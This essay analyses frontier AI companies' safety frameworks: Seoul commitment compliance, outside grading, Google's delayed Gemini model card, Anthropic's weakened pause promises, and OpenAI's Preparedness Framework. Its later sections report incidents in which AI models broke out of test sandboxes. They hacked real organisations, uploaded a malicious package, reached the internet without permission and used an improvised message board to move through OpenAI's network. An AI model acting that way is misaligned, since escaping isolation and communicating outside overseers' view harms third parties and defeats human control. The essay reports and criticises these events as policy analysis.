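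The word "meaningful" is harder to apply. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a difficult laboratory task with the tools of 2021, and 25% could do it with the model's help. OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify whether an increase of 15 percentage points is meaningful. The most direct way to measure the increase is a human uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers in July 2026, found that none had run such a trial on the flagship model under review. Companies can use other tests, such as expert-written questions, but then they have to guess how much a model's answers would help someone in a real laboratory.

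Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds by saying that they allow flexibility while the science is young. That is reasonable, since a precise number based on a poor test may be worse than an honest judgement, but qualitative thresholds leave outsiders with little to check.

### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks well before the deadline, and several other companies published theirs in the days before the Paris summit. xAI had only a draft. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the promises, reported nine days after the deadline that most signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept them.

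Four more companies joined the original 16 at various points after Seoul. One of them, the chip maker NVIDIA, had no framework when METR compiled an earlier version of its list of published policies, but had produced one by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* puts the 20 signatories into these groups:

- **Published a framework (12):** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.
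- **Published something else (2):** IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.
- **Published nothing (6):** 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Missing the deadline was about as clear a breach as a voluntary commitment allows, because anyone could check whether a framework had been published. Neither company seems to have faced much consequence beyond low grades.

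Not all of the 12 published frameworks contained what the companies had promised. According to METR's lists, only six set conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and Amazon set conditions only for halting deployment, NVIDIA and Magic only for halting development, and Cohere for neither. Three frameworks had no capability thresholds, although the Seoul text allows thresholds of other kinds, such as estimates of risk.

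### How good the frameworks are

METR's comparison records which parts each framework has, and METR says that listing a policy is not an endorsement. Two other assessments were attempts to judge the frameworks' quality.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 frameworks in December 2025. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored only 54%, though that was still three times the median of about 18%. The assessment also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

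The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, left its grading to a panel of seven outside experts. They used evidence available up to 3 June 2026 and judged the frameworks on four criteria, which come from the research group SaferAI:

- **Risk identification:** whether the company looks for dangers systematically.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** whether it turns its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds.
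- **Risk treatment:** whether its precautions are thorough and it keeps monitoring them.
- **Risk governance:** whether it has clear responsibility for risk and independent oversight.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- |
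| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |

These grades are the panel's opinions, formed without fixed weights for the four criteria. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. The grades also reflect more than the documents, since Z.ai and Alibaba got slightly better marks than the other companies without frameworks for having dedicated safety teams. Even so, xAI, which had published a framework, scored only one step above two companies that had published none.

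xAI's case complicates the common demand for numbers. Its framework relies on quantitative benchmarks more than most, and the panel found some of its thresholds useful. But the version METR compared described measures that xAI "may utilize", and the panel found that no procedure connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release. Nor did xAI name anyone with authority to make that decision, or any body to audit it. The reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". A precise threshold is of little use if nothing has to happen when a model crosses it.

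Google DeepMind's framework covers a wider range of dangers. It sets Critical Capability Levels for misuse, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions. The reviewers praised the way it matches these levels to security standards from RAND. Their main complaint was that the framework does not make clear which body inside Google could stop a release if executives wanted to go ahead.

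Meta got credit for describing in detail how an attacker might use its models. In the version METR quoted, Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival has already released a model that gives attackers the same help, Meta could argue that its own model adds nothing unique. OpenAI's 2021 baseline, by contrast, is fixed. The reviewers also criticised Meta for narrowing the risks that count and for giving its board no power over deployment decisions.

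The panel's broadest criticism was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause unilaterally when a model became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had conditions for halting both development and deployment. Axios concluded in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments put a lasting alternative in place.

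Whether this retreat broke the Seoul commitments depends on the clause that lets companies change their approach. The promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model has no exception for competition, so a company that goes ahead because a rival has done so appears to break it. A company could answer that the clause applies to every paragraph, including the one with that promise, as long as it explains the change. The critics have the better argument, because the signatories gave the state of the science as the reason their approaches might change, and a competitor's carelessness does not make a dangerous model safer. But the wording is loose enough for a company to defend itself plausibly.

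### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented accusation that a company broke the Seoul commitments concerns Google. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, which it called its "most advanced model for complex tasks" in *Gemini 2.5*, the launch announcement. It did not publish a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, drew attention to the omission two weeks later. Their reporting, TIME's and the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* give this sequence:

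| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google released the model |
| 2 April | Google told *Fortune* that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the release was "experimental" |
| 16 April | Google published a short model card, 22 days after the release, for what it now called the "Preview" version |
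| 28 April | Google added a 17-page document on specific tests, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them |
| 29 August | PauseAI, a campaign group, published an open letter to Google from 60 UK parliamentarians |

The parliamentarians, including former defence secretary Des Browne, accused Google of a "failure to honour" its promises and "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks. It had already told Fortune in April that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate".

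Much of the disagreement is about what counts as deployment. The companies promised to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it, but the commitments don't define deployment. Google maintained that an experimental release was a limited trial to collect feedback and improve the model, and that it would publish the model card with the production launch. The parliamentarians wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it.

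*The latest AI news we announced in March* says Google made the model available to all Gemini users within days, which does not fit Google's description of a limited trial. TIME put the number of free users in the hundreds of millions. PauseAI regards the Experimental and Preview versions as essentially the same model. If so, Google's label decided when the public got a safety report, even though the danger to the public was the same under either name. The Seoul text has no exemption for experimental models, so the label could help Google only if an experimental release did not count as deployment.

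The definition of deployment matters most for outside testing. Google confirmed to TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, but only after the release on 25 March. If that release counted as deployment, the institute had no part in the assessment that was supposed to come before it, but if deployment meant a later production launch, the institute may well have tested the model in time.

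Even on the parliamentarians' definition, two of the accusations run into weak wording:

- **Assessing risks before deployment.** Google says it did this, and nobody has shown otherwise. The text adds that assessments "should" consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to Google. PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the spirit of this paragraph.
- **Reporting on the model.** The companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but they set no deadline. A report that arrives 22 days late for the public may still be on time under the text.

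The accusation that Google failed to explain outsiders' involvement is stronger, and it does not depend on the meaning of deployment. Google had promised to explain how, if at all, governments took part in assessing its models. In April it would not answer reporters' direct questions about whether the British or American institutes had tested this one, and it did not mention such testing in any technical report up to June. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. Google could say that the paragraph requires a general explanation of its process, not an account of every model, and that it eventually gave TIME an answer. But by declining to answer the reporters' questions, Google at least broke the promise as most people would understand it.

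At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had still not given the UK AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Google's delay was not unusual for the industry. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report for Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025. It published none for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". That argument had some basis, because the Seoul text applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and OpenAI's own reasoning models did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. xAI had published no report on Grok 4 by late August, more than a month after releasing it. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's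 director, said the group had focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

The parliamentarians also asked Google to commit to a timetable for future safety reports, and to name the outside testers for each release and say when they did their work. Meeting these requests would have closed most of the gaps in the text. Google was free to ignore them, because the signatories had not given the British government or anyone else the power to investigate a complaint, rule on it or order a remedy.

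### How the frameworks entered law

The Seoul commitments helped make safety frameworks standard. METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered three, and by December 2025 it covered twelve. The rush to publish just before the Paris summit is good evidence that the deadline had some effect, though some of the later companies might have published anyway.

Lawmakers could then make such a framework a legal requirement. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to include in its framework the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must also "comply with" its framework, so failing to follow it can now be illegal.

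Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one above the level their model has reached. Many of the voluntary thresholds would probably not meet the measurability requirement. Companies that sign the code therefore have to define the next tier before they have a finished model at that level and a commercial reason to define the tier leniently.

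## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal in 2026

Much like the European rule, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), originally required the company to define the next level of danger before it trained a model at the current one. Anthropic also promised to stop training stronger models whenever the precautions they needed were not ready. It dropped the requirement in March 2025 and the promise in February 2026.

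### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for work with dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the leading models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities. A model reached ASL-3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing for an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean something like causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left the definition of ASL-4 for later.

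Each level required containment measures, mainly security against model theft, and deployment measures, which had to be ready before anyone used the model. ASL-3 security had to make theft by criminals and other non-state attackers unlikely. Before deployment, world-class experts had to spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying to get useful help from the model, without succeeding.

If Anthropic's ability to build models outran its ability to meet these requirements, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The procedure had four steps:

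1. Test for signs of the next level every three months, and each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold. (Effective compute measures how much processing power a model of that ability would have needed without improvements in training methods.)
2. If a test gave a warning, continue training only if the next level's containment measures were in place.
3. If they were not, pause and find out whether the test had been too cautious.
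4. If the danger was real, wait until the measures were ready. If the model had already passed the next level, lock access to its weights and consider deleting them.

Anthropic aimed to set the tests so that a model that had just triggered a warning would need about six times more effective compute to become dangerous. If a model fell just short of a warning at an effective compute of C, Anthropic would test again at 4C, before the model became dangerous at about 6C.

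Anthropic also promised to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

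### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported several lapses. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed around the sixfold margin. Version 2.0, effective 15 October 2024, doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin, because the science of testing could not support such a precise figure. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing failures that outsiders would probably never have discovered, but it resolved some of them by relaxing the rules it had broken.

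Version 2.1 ended the commitment to define each level in advance. Anthropic considered this commitment needlessly complex because dangerous abilities do not develop in neat groups. The policy gained two higher capability thresholds, for models that could help state weapons programmes or dramatically speed up AI progress. But version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still left the details of the ASL-4 precautions for a future update.

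Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month that Anthropic first activated ASL-3 precautions. It narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to protect against. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 also excluded any insider who had standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access, although these employees are the best placed to steal a model.

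Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the ASL-3 danger came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That is reasonable as a judgment of likelihood, but a single thief who posted the weights online would also give everyone unguarded access. The timing makes the edit look bad. Anthropic relaxed the standard in the month it had to meet it, which raises the suspicion that it could not meet the old one, and it published nothing that would let outsiders check.

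The activation of ASL-3 is still the best evidence that the RSP changed what Anthropic did. To meet the standard, the company built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop them. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because staff who wanted to launch a model had to get the safeguards working first. Anthropic also described the cost as reasonable, so the episode doesn't show what it would have done if the cost had been high.

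### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. Its promises to delay are much narrower than the earlier ones:

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operative words | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" |
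| When they apply | Whenever precautions fall behind the model's abilities | When a model in training is at least as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, and that security isn't ready | When Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close |
| When the pause ends | When the precautions are ready | When the security is ready | When Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
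| If competitors carry on | The pause continues, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Anthropic may carry on too |

Version 3.0 defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic made one other promise to delay such models. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk of catastrophe, it will match their precautions before going ahead.

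The exception for competitors in version 2.2 shows that Anthropic had already been moving in this direction. But that version required the company to meet its own standard unless a rival's recklessness gave it a reason to lower that standard. Under version 3.0, it can proceed unless it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or very careful. The difference matters most when Anthropic doesn't know how far behind or how careful its rivals are, which it concedes will often be the case.

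Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing did not prove that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models had appeared by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the precautions that Anthropic expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company. RAND had described its strictest standard for protecting weights, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

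Anthropic could have solved the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and that it preferred to change the promise openly before reaching those levels.

Anthropic may have been close to these capability thresholds. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this ability was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause on its own. It required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had in place for some models, and a written case that the risks of misaligned models were under control. The higher thresholds required ASL-4 precautions that Anthropic had never specified, and keeping the old promise at those levels could have become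 very expensive.

Version 3.0 also contains no promise to keep the company's finances ready for a pause, though Anthropic could probably afford a short one. According to Mowshowitz, it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. That is nearly twice the purchase and lease commitments that its later prospectus listed as due within a year.

### Who approved the change

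The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, propose changes to the RSP. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The procedure has been broadly the same since 2023, so the trustees could object to the removal of the promise to pause but could not block it. Anthropic did not say in its announcement what the trustees advised or how the directors voted.

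The trustees could have had more influence through the board, but when the board approved version 3.0, they had still not used their right to appoint a majority of its directors.

In version 2.2, Anthropic had promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect". It announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, which gave the public at most a few hours' notice and no time to object. The new version explicitly allows publication "prior to or on its effective date".

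### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced the promise with a requirement to publish its plans and explain its decisions. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is for internal testing to find more weaknesses in its safeguards than outside participants in its reward programme do. Anthropic calls these public goals, not "hard commitments", and grades its own progress. It says it will try to avoid lowering a goal just because it cannot meet it. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. These were among the easier goals, since starting a security project is much simpler than making a model hard to steal.

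Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The company must explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks and disclose important changes to its precautions since the previous report. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions.

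The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports. But if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This is the closest the trustees come to a veto over a model, but it has two weaknesses. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and so presumably decides whether a decision depends heavily enough on that argument to require the trustees' approval. The board could also remove the requirement after merely consulting the trustees.

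Anthropic has revised the policy four more times:

- **Version 3.1, 2 April 2026:** made clear that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and that the test for a highly capable model is faster AI progress overall, not more productive researchers.
- **Version 3.2, 29 April:** let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and gave it the power to approve the reviewers.
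- **Version 3.3, 26 May:** changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.
- **Version 3.4, 8 July:** changed the threshold for automated research again, and reduced the number of employees who must receive unredacted Risk Reports.

Under version 3.4, which was still current in mid-November, a model does not cross the research threshold if AI progress as a whole is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may continue. But the change means that AI could be doing a very large share of the research before the strictest parts of the policy apply.

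Unredacted reports used to go to all staff with regular security clearance. Anthropic now has to share them with at least 200 people, less than 4% of the roughly 5,300 employees it had in September. The company understandably wanted to protect sensitive information as it grew. But Anthropic also relies on employees who have seen the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much.

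### Why one company might not want to pause alone

Anthropic's central argument for the rewrite is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, it argues, the careless ones will set the pace and the others will lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said in February that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

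An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Companies A and B can each pause or continue, and each loses 100 points if there is a catastrophe. The risk is 2% if both pause and 10% otherwise, because a single company can build the dangerous model on its own. Each company's expected payoff is:

payoff = revenue − (risk × 100)

| | A's revenue | B's revenue | Risk | A's payoff | B's payoff |
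|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 6 | 6 | 10% | −4 | −4 |
| Only A pauses | 0 | 14 | 10% | −10 | 4 |
| Both pause | 5 | 5 | 2% | 3 | 3 |

Suppose A promises to pause no matter what B does. B then gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by pausing, so it continues. A has given up its revenue, and the risk is still 10%.

Now suppose A promises to pause only as long as B does. If B continues, A will resume, so B can no longer have the market to itself. B gets 3 if it pauses and −4 if it continues, so it pauses and the risk falls to 2%. The conditional promise protects the public better here, provided that each company can see what the other is doing and respond quickly.

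This assumes that A's pause alone doesn't change the risk. If it cut the risk to 7%, A would still lose by pausing alone, with a payoff of −7 instead of −4. It would gain only if its pause brought the risk below 4%. But the public doesn't share A's revenue and would be safer after any reduction. A pause can therefore benefit everyone else even when it hurts the company. Anthropic has not estimated how much its own pause would reduce the danger.

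Version 3.0 is also much less likely than A's promise to produce a joint pause. A has only one competitor to watch, while Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor at the frontier. If there are four competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all four qualify is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. One careless company releases Anthropic from the promise, so the other three gain little by being careful.

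The promise to delay while Anthropic has a significant lead makes more sense, because a company that is well ahead can delay to work on safety without losing the market to a competitor. But Anthropic decides whether it has a lead, and frontier developers rarely stay far ahead for long.

### Whether the promise ever constrained Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, took significant responsibility for the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One critic commented on his post that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". On this view, Anthropic would have paused only if its leaders thought it was a good idea at the time, which they could have done without a policy.

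The same critic recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the RSP as binding the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also accused the company of breaking promises that many people had relied on. Anthropic had itself encouraged people to see the policy as a promise. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's interest in such policies, the company stressed that it was adopting the RSP "unilaterally" and called the pause perhaps its most notable aspect.

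Karnofsky replied that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He conceded that it had been easy to think the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He had hoped that companies' conditional promises would build support for regulation that applied to everyone. Political support fell well short of that hope, and he thought it made sense to concentrate on transparency instead. He also said he had seen few concrete examples of people who had relied on the promise.

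He is right that the board could always change the text. But his account of the warnings fits version 2.2 better than the original. The original mentioned loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, and it rejected the idea that competitors' dangerous models could excuse Anthropic's. Someone who read the policy in 2023 had good reason to expect a pause even if other companies kept going.

Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards, so the critics go too far if they mean that the RSP never constrained anything. But Anthropic could afford those safeguards, and the promise to pause was meant for a time when stopping would be expensive and its leaders would be tempted to continue. They removed the promise when they saw that time approaching. Being open about the change was better than quietly weakening the definitions of ASL-4 and ASL-5, but that openness does not help anyone who joined the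 company, or argued against stricter laws, because they believed the promise.

Anthropic could have made the promise harder to withdraw without making it permanent. For example, it could have required the Trust's consent, or six months' public notice, before weakening it. Under either rule, Anthropic could still have corrected mistakes, and employees and lawmakers would have had time to respond.

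The change may also affect other developers. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, which it had hoped would start a "race to the top". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that both companies have since weakened their own promises to pause. There is no evidence that they were following Anthropic, but a company that hopes others will copy its commitments has to expect that they may also copy its decisions to weaken them.

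### The pauses of summer 2026

Five months after the rewrite, Anthropic had a reason to pause that was largely unrelated to the thresholds it had been debating. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The incidents began in April. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

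In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations. It had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In these environments, a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success, so a poorly isolated environment can both reward the model for reaching outside systems and allow it to do so.

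Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), which was then in force, did not require either step. Its promises to delay covered only highly capable models, and Anthropic does not appear to have declared that it had one. Even with such a model, Anthropic would have had to delay only if it had clear evidence of a lead, and Mowshowitz thought that it was struggling against OpenAI that quarter. For other cases, the most relevant passage says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, which commits the company only to considering a pause.

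The old policy would probably not have required these steps either. Version 2.2 had no capability threshold for hacking, only a promise to keep assessing the risk. Version 1.0 came closer. For ASL-3 models, it required Anthropic to monitor internal use for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions" and respond promptly to alarms, though a prompt response need not be a pause. Both versions focused on what a model could do, whereas the immediate failure in 2026 was in how Anthropic had isolated its tests.

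Anthropic stopped some work when no promise obliged it to, which is evidence that its leaders will make some sacrifice for safety, but weaker evidence that they would make a large one. The models had broken into other organisations' computers, and repeating the tests could have caused more damage and exposed the company to lawsuits just before its stock market listing. OpenAI also paused some of its training that August, so Anthropic gave up less of its competitive position than it would have by stopping alone. The pause was narrow enough that in September Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz considered clearly the best model available.

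A pause under Appendix A of the policy, which contains the remaining promises to delay, would be much harder. Those promises take effect only when a model dramatically accelerates AI research. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to reach that point, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't.

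## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Hugging Face incident

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before the promise became very expensive to keep. In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's models reached the top danger level for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework, which still contained a similar promise. By then OpenAI was also dealing with an attack that some of its other models had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

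### What the framework requires

OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023. The version in force during these events, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025. It covers only severe harm, meaning either the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

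In each category, the High level covers known kinds of threat and the Critical level covers new ones. For the two categories that matter most here, the thresholds are roughly these:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
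| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or for several months produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development and have adequate safeguards before releasing it | "Halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |

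Before OpenAI deploys a model rated High in cybersecurity internally at large scale, it must also have safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, points out that no other category triggers this requirement. OpenAI reasoned that a model able to get around "sandboxing or monitoring services" could undermine the company's control of every other risk. (A sandbox is an isolated computing environment for running untrusted software.) OpenAI had described this danger 15 months before the attack on Hugging Face.

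The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff whom OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms, reviews test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The SSC can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The framework predates the restructuring agreements, so it does not mention the SSC's own power to halt a release.

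OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. That last condition is weak because any margin satisfies it. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 80 on an invented 100-point scale and a careless rival's scored 20, OpenAI could drop to 21 and still meet it. The limit on overall risk is more useful, but OpenAI itself judges whether a change stays within it.

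Even so, this clause is stricter than Anthropic's current policy, which lets Anthropic go ahead when it is uncertain about competitors. OpenAI may not lower its safeguards because of such uncertainty.

### The second framework, written for regulators

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. This document counts as OpenAI's safety framework under the Californian law, so it is the one the state can penalise OpenAI for breaking. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires.

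Not For Private Gain calls the new document watered down and lists four things that it weakens or leaves out. The two texts compare as follows:

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping development | OpenAI must halt at Critical until it has specified safeguards | No instruction to halt, although the top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as Critical |
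| Third-party testing | OpenAI "will work with third-parties" if it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and such testing is feasible | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts |
| Safety Advisory Group | Approves the threat models, reviews whether a model has crossed a threshold, and assesses whether safeguards are sufficient | Makes recommendations that inform the decision |
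| Internally deployed models | Covers significant agents that only OpenAI uses, and Critical models still in development | Covers mainly models released externally, and "in some cases" internal ones that might circumvent oversight |

The critics are right about halting development. The 2026 text lets OpenAI approve continued development when the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that OpenAI should not approve it otherwise, but a company could argue for a long time about what is acceptable, and it would find an instruction to halt much harder to dispute.

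They are also right about internal models, and this gap turned out to matter most. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The exception for models that circumvent oversight describes what that model did, but the phrase "in some cases" lets OpenAI decide when it applies. It is also unclear whether a model being tested counts as deployed.

The other two gaps are smaller than they look. OpenAI's older promise on third-party testing applies only if OpenAI decides that a model needs it, so "will" gives outsiders little more assurance than "may" would. The advisory group loses its defined responsibilities, but the 2026 text refers readers to the older framework for details of how OpenAI makes deployment decisions, and that framework already allowed the chief executive to overrule the group.

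The critics give less attention to what the new document adds. It covers loss of control, harmful manipulation, and nuclear and radiological weapons, none of which the older framework tracks as a main category. It counts harm as severe when a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also requires OpenAI to show the SSC any material changes and publish them, with reasons, within 30 days, which the older framework does not.

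When the state can enforce a document, a company has a legal motive to leave out any promise the law doesn't require. OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical therefore remained voluntary.

### The warnings of May and June

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, and it intended many of them to work in isolation. On 12 May an agent left a message for other agents on an internal software service, according to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By 26 May an agent had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the information did not reach the people who would later deal with the consequences.

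The Preparedness Framework gave that team little guidance. For models rated High, it required security controls during development, including isolated workloads, constant monitoring and prompt repair of known weaknesses. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models later involved in the attack, as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI describes the main research model as comparable in scale, so the same controls presumably applied to both. An agent reaching the internet without permission was a sign that isolation had failed, but the framework did not require staff to report such a sign to the Safety Advisory Group or the SSC, or to stop the training run.

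A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced the activity to agents using the improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

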